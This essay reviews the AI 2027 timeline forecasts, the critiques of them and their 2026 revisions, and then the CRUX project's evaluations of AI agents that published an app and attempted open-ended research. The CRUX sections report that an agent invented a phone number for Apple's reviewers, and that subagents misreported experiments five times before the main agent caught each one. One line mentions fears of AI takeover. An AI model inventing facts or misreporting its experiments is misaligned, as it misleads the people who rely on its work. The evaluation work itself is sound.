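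On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon would become infinite around the start of 2029, just as software efficiency does in Eth and Davidson's model when r is above 1. Titotal objected that this date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction, and not on how capable AI was at the start or how capable a superhuman coder must be.

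Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten working years. Leaving out any help AI gives to research, the two curves take this long to get there:

| Time horizon at the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 percent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Starting 60 billion times lower adds more than 13 years on the steady curve but only eight months on the accelerating one. When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the forecast's own program, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, so the most alarming part of the forecast hardly changed. But the median moved to 2035, presumably because the steady curve is sensitive to the starting point.

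The forecast therefore depended heavily on the 10 percent figure, but its first version gave no range of uncertainty for it. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that people seem to find it easier to move from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has few examples of year-long projects.

Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the points about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. This is the strongest part of the critique, because it shows that the data were consistent with both a superhuman coder within five years and a much slower advance.

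Other problems were easier to fix. The forecasters had widely shared a graph of the accelerating trend that did not come from their model. The second method included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, but the program used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fit. Even the steady curve accelerated once the program added AI's help with research. Titotal ran that part backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about 66 percent faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

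### What the authors changed

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, promised to correct the graph and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, which titotal had shown to point the other way. Lifland kept the accelerating curve, arguing that the case for it is much stronger at long time horizons because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. Without the curve, he said, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still above 10 percent.

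Lifland had posted a revised model shortly before the critique appeared. It put a range around the 10 percent figure and moved his median dates about two years later, to 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He first wrote that titotal's points would not move his overall median much, then edited the reply to say that they plausibly would.

According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the dispute is about how closely a forecast has to match past data, and titotal sometimes asked for too close a match. Lifland regarded his forecast as the best available and challenged others to do better. Titotal declined to offer an alternative and thought people should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

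FutureSearch had disagreed from the start. In April 2025, its median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2032, while the other forecasters' models gave 2027 or 2028. Lifland pointed out that a graph at the top of the supplement showed all three forecasts, which made clear how much the answer depended on judgment. But the story follows a single timeline, so people who read only the story probably missed the disagreement.

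In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted part of titotal's objection. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve can reach very different dates. They still use time horizons but now give more weight to uplift.

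### 65 percent or 17 percent

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. They averaged the 15 predictions by category because seven concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging them individually gave 75 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

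Progress relative to AI 2027's predictions varied widely by category. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. Growth in METR's time horizon was on schedule compared with typical runs of the April 2025 model, but was only 66 percent as fast as in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

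Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, thought the 65 percent was misleading. In his 2026 review, *Is AI 2027 coming true?*, he argued that it mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, while the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. He reported that the authors' own figure for this uplift was only 17 percent.

In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. Uplift is lower for research as a whole than for coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doubles their coding speed, their work takes three quarters as long, an uplift of 1.33. Waiting for chips to run experiments lowers the figure further.

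Newman had taken the 17 percent to mean that uplift was 17 percent of what AI 2027 predicted. Kokotajlo answered in the comments that he and his coauthors had overestimated uplift at the start of the story, and that it had since risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower level. Suppose, hypothetically, that they believed uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and would reach 1.5 within a year, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.33. The actual gain of 0.23 is larger than the predicted gain of 0.2, but uplift is only 0.03 above their assumed starting point, which is 15 percent of the predicted gain.

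Lifland explained the figure differently, writing that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 83 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's explanation fits their February grading better. They wrote there that uplift at the end of 2025 was about where they had once thought it was at the start of the scenario. That puts the world roughly eight months behind the scenario on uplift. If uplift kept rising at the predicted rate, the lag would stay at eight months, a much smaller miss than 17 percent suggests.

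Newman was right that uplift matters most, but nobody can observe it directly, and Lifland called the estimate an educated guess. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 made open-source developers slower, although the developers believed they were working faster. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median coding uplift of 2. One reader noted that individual answers in Anthropic's reports ranged from a 30 percent to a 700 percent speedup.

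The authors also told Newman that company revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. Newman put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. He thought this was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggested, and he attributed the shortfall partly to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. He corrected his article twice and said he should have contacted the authors before publishing.

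Newman had also written that the two camps' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish the camps before then, and Newman changed it to say that they do not diverge "much". A reader thought the scenario was two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and that predicting the first correctly is little evidence for the second. That objection is strongest against the benchmark and revenue predictions and weaker against uplift, which should rise before the leap if AI 2027 is right.

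### What forecasters got wrong about 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, also asked 421 people to predict results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers, and Cotra came third among the respondents. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's channels. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

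| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
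| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters, who were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was already about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion. They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training.

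They overestimated public concern and progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because different models had together solved 87 percent of the problems. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty questions a likelier cause. It implies a ceiling of about 84 percent, which the models could have passed together because some answers had leaked. If so, 88 percent was out of reach, and the 85 percent forecast in *AI 2027* very nearly was.

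In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them later. A person can agree with Lifland about next year's benchmark scores and still think, as Erdil does, that the scores are weak evidence of when AI will replace workers. The survey is therefore good evidence of how well this group forecasts benchmarks, but it does little to show who is right on the larger question.

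### The authors' forecasts in 2026

The authors moved their dates later during 2025, and the joint essay gave their medians as of November. Newspapers then reported the change, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in several articles, including one in *The Guardian*. During 2026 their forecasts moved earlier.

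| Published | Events compared with *AI 2027* | Forecasts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65 percent of its pace | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90 percent of its pace | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo 50 percent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Speedup from AI five months ahead | Superhuman AI researcher: all the authors, likely in 2027 |

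The forecasters consider coding fully automated when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher stage comes later, when a company would choose its AI researchers over the best human team in the world working without AI. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove the forecasts wrong.

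The August forecast relies mainly on a simple calculation about coding uplift. It tracks uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, and assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate:

1. Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, a gain of 1.
2. He estimated that the gain doubles every five months.
3. He put the uplift at which coding is fully automated at 20, a gain of 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028.

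This curve has no built-in date at which it reaches infinity, so it avoids titotal's main objection, although the full model accelerates as it approaches full automation. The curve's weak point is its starting value. A newer METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

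The doubling time also matters. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Taken at face value, the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually far above the trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. He chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, and the authors conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased. Co-author Brendan Halstead put the chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 at 60 percent, down from the model's 70 percent.

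The August grading also found clear misses. The scenario has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which apparently had not happened, and security at the leading American companies was weaker than it described. The scenario was closer on Chinese models, which were about four months behind American ones rather than six.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

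The change in November followed a report by METR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) says METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures team converted this into a speedup from AI of about 1.7 and concluded that the speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, it had been among the measures furthest behind.

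However, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI itself would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. In the scenario, the multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 already made overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. METR's estimate could therefore put Anthropic many months behind the scenario or well ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

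Other evidence suggests that AI is taking on more of the research. Halstead reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, or judging which ideas are worth trying. Those tests used questions with checkable answers, which probably makes them easier than choosing a research programme.

None of these figures measures whether the speedup sustains itself. That depends on r, which compares gains in software with the research effort behind them, and uplift can be high even when r is low. Anthropic's uplift could rise for years because the company buys more chips and trains larger models, then level off when that growth slows. A stronger sign of a feedback loop would be uplift that kept accelerating while computing power grew at a constant rate.

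The best evidence against the November forecast comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of real tasks AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks, which select tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and so leave out much of the mess of real work.

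Progress on METR's benchmark may also fall behind the scenario. In the central version of AI 2027, AI can complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The preview of Mythos managed about three hours in May, so the time horizon would have to double roughly every six weeks to reach that level.

Slow growth in task length does not rule out a large uplift, since a company could gain a lot by handing AI thousands of short tasks. But it is harder to believe that AI will soon run whole research projects, as a superhuman AI researcher would have to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but thought that some people were overreacting and that others were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported about themselves.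 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was more alarmed. He thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

The two sides also rely on evidence about different companies. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, and Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures on real tasks.

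## The CRUX project's tests of whether AI agents can do AI research

Much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies, and outsiders can rarely check it. Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to collect their own evidence. In April 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that gives AI agents long, realistic tasks and studies what they do. The first test was to publish an iPhone app, and the second was to do AI research.

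### Who takes part

A core team of five, including Narayanan and Kapoor, runs the tests. Twelve other founding members advised on the first test. They include Helen Toner, who wrote up the 2025 workshop on automating AI research; Steve Newman of Second Thoughts; Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest; and researchers from Stanford, Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

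None of the *AI 2027* authors is a member of CRUX. The launch essay thanks Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt for conversations that informed the project, and Carlini for comments on the first task. Only two of the joint essay's five authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, are in CRUX. The launch essay does not present the project as the metrics the five had promised, so CRUX is best regarded as a separate effort with a similar purpose.

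### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores can be too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. Passing also doesn't mean the work is usable, since software maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

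Scores can also be too low. An agent capable of a task may fail because a website requires users to prove they are human. Benchmarks need many runs, which limits spending on each one, whereas Carlini spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a single C compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. An average over many low-budget runs also reveals little about the best an agent can do with a large budget and some help, which governments need to know if they want early warning.

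In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. The agent usually works in the real world instead of a simulation, and people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The researchers then read the agent's logs to find out how it succeeded or failed.

With this method, nobody can repeat a run exactly, and a handful of runs is too few to rank one model above another. In the version published as a paper in May, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add that one success under favourable conditions shows what an agent can do but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent with better tools might have succeeded.

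### An agent that published an iPhone app

For the first test, the team had Claude Opus 4.6, running in the assistant program OpenClaw, build an app and submit it to Apple. The team was more interested in Apple's other requirements, such as security certificates, a public privacy policy and a review by Apple's staff, than in the code. The agent built and submitted a simple breathing exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple took ten days to approve it.

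The team counted two errors. The agent could not find the account credentials it had received earlier, and a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the team noticed only in a later check. The count is generous because it leaves out a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. The team stepped in four more times because of Apple's requirements or faults in the test setup. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test did not show how the agent would handle them.

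Building and submitting the app cost about $25 in model usage, and the total was about $1,000, so accounts that give either figure are correct. Kapoor and colleagues attribute 97.5 percent of the total to checking whether Apple had approved the app, which the agent at first did every five minutes. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being told to, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. A spammer could avoid most of this expense by checking less often, so the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

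### How a shadow evaluation works

The second test needed a research question whose answer the agent could not look up, and a judge who could tell good research from bad. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call their solution a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked its authors to grade what the agent wrote.

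Earlier tests of AI research had mostly used tasks with a score to improve, and agents do well on these. In one project, an agent adjusted how a small language model was trained, using five-minute trials, and made the training 11 percent faster within two days. But a researcher also has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start again.

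A few developers had instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, and some had been accepted. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. Conference review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

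The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, by researchers including David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, was about language models' personas, or stable patterns of behaviour. The researchers asked whether they could describe personas as positions in a space of traits and control them by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

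The second paper, whose lead author was Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerned models such as TabPFN that make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data.

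The test proceeded as follows:

1. The original authors wrote the question without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set a budget they thought sufficient.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw received the question, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and access to the web. It had five days, which the team later extended to six.
3. The agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI review tools.
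4. The original authors graded the final paper on the form that NeurIPS reviewers use.

### What the agents could do unaided

Both agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The only technical problem that needed human help was a bug in OpenClaw. The team also granted the extra day and asked for a clearer rewrite of each paper.

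This was better than the team's collaborators had expected. Twelve of them, including some of the original authors, had made predictions before seeing any results.

| Question | Predictions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will the original authors rate a paper a weak accept or better? | Median 30% | No, they rejected both |
| Will an agent get stuck in errors it cannot resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | No, apart from the OpenClaw bug |
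| Will it take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Will it report results selectively? | 7 of 11 said yes | The team found no evidence of this |
| Will it misreport an experiment? | 4 of 11 said yes | Subagents did so five times, and the main agent caught each one |

The fourth row is open to dispute. Africa wrote in his review that the results seemed clearly to come from choices made after the fact, which is close to selective reporting. The team defined cheating more narrowly, as misrepresenting evidence to support a more attractive conclusion, and found that the agents did the opposite by abandoning attractive claims for negative ones.

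### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, Africa gave the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

Africa objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The agent trained the model on text typical of each trait, and its main measure then counted words typical of that trait, so the method might exaggerate how much control the agent had achieved. The paper also conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method, which left the purpose of changing them unclear. Africa did find it significant that a model could take on the style of a misaligned AI without giving badly misaligned answers.

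The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried do not work, so its experiments may have been right even though its conclusion did not follow. The paper then proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs, but Nguyen thought this method largely copied earlier work.

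### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five recurring failures:

- Poor judgment of what publishable research requires. Both agents relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked data and treated weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to setbacks. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Africa remarked that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."
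- Failure to start again. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never returned to the search, though it could have started a subagent with no memory of the failures.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
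- Drift from instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them unread. Only one agent used the paid review that the team had provided.

The co-authors disagreed about what caused these failures. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had become locked into early conclusions.

Toner and colleagues had ranked coming up with ideas as harder for AI than engineering or running experiments. The shadow evaluation suggests that initial ideas may be easier than they thought, since both original authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents failed later, when they had to decide which disappointing results to believe and what to try instead.

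### The repeat with a second model

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's software for running agents. The agent again ran experiments too small to be conclusive and reported a negative result. It did improve on the first agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data, by finding a real data set that had changed over time.

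It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours unused and only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the repeat reproduced nearly all the failures, but they report no score from Nguyen for this paper. So the repeat is good evidence that OpenClaw did not cause the failures, but weaker evidence about the quality of the second agent's research.

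### Biases and objections

Kirgis and colleagues write that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The graders are co-authors of the study. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, is an author of the original TabPFN paper.

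The team recruited collaborators with different expectations, recorded their predictions and published the reviews. It released the logs and the agent's paper for the personas test, but withheld both for the TabPFN test because the original paper is not yet public. Outsiders can therefore fully check only one of the two rejections. Some of the faults are objective, such as the missing figures in the personas paper and the excess pages in both. Independent experts could test the more subjective criticisms by grading the agents' papers mixed with human-written ones.

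The sample is also small. If an agent could write an acceptable paper 30 percent of the time, as the median collaborator predicted, two independent attempts would both fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so two rejections don't rule out that rate. The standard was also high. If the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on a quarter of decisions and a second review would have rejected half of the accepted papers, the conference must accept only about a quarter of submissions. But the papers' scores of 1 and 2 were well below the borderline.

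The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets of the agent's session in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the two papers were equally poor. But the run with more resets received the lower score, although two papers are too few to show a connection. The lost context could also explain some of the agent's drift from its instructions. The repeat in Codex answers the concern about the bug better than the comparison of the two papers does.

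A reader of the team's newsletter pointed out that the test measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a plan. If a better scaffold fixed the failures, the improvement should not be credited to the model. Before the runs, 11 of the 12 collaborators thought that if the agent failed to answer the question well, a stronger scaffold would or might fix the problem. The team had Claude Fable 5 redesign the scaffold after two pilot runs, but the new rules did not seem to address the main problems.

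### How each camp can read the result

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, see an unresolved bottleneck. They expect fast progress on tasks where a computer can check success, such as making existing models more efficient, but doubt that this alone can lead to explosive progress. They also expect new bottlenecks to appear as old ones disappear. For example, few people foresaw how much AI companies would depend on energy infrastructure. They argue that if such bottlenecks are hard to remove, even a hundredfold speedup of the work AI can do would speed up research only a little.

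How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the research is open-ended. If AI did 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would go 4.8 times as fast, more than the multiplier of 4 that *AI 2027* gives for March 2027. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. Companies may be able to improve their models a great deal by pursuing measurable targets, and the skills needed to write a conference paper may not be the most important ones.

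Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can therefore accept the result without changing their forecast. *AI 2027* describes the best AI of early 2026 as strong at well-specified coding and weak at long tasks, which fits these agents fairly well. The models are also improving. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the original authors. Halstead's preliminary report that Claude Opus 5 matched experts at judging research ideas suggests models may soon gain the missing skill, although those questions had checkable answers. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

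The AI reviewers provide another argument for fast progress. They never accepted a draft in the agents' own review process, and they noticed many of the faults that the human experts found, including the hand-picked traits. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, companies could train models on the reviewers' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. Running the same reviewers on the original authors' papers would be an easy first check. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, so at least some AI reviewers are too lenient to train on.

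Forecasts in METR's 2025 pilot implied that superforecasters and experts would disagree more if AI failed at month-long, open-ended research projects. Shadow evaluations use a similar task, so if AI fails one, that may also increase their disagreement.

Later runs could be more revealing because the two camps expect different results. If Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, agents should soon write papers that experts accept. CRUX planned a new test every one or two months, but the second took longer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Kapoor and Narayanan want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future evaluations, which would let someone from the other camp help decide beforehand what counts as a pass.
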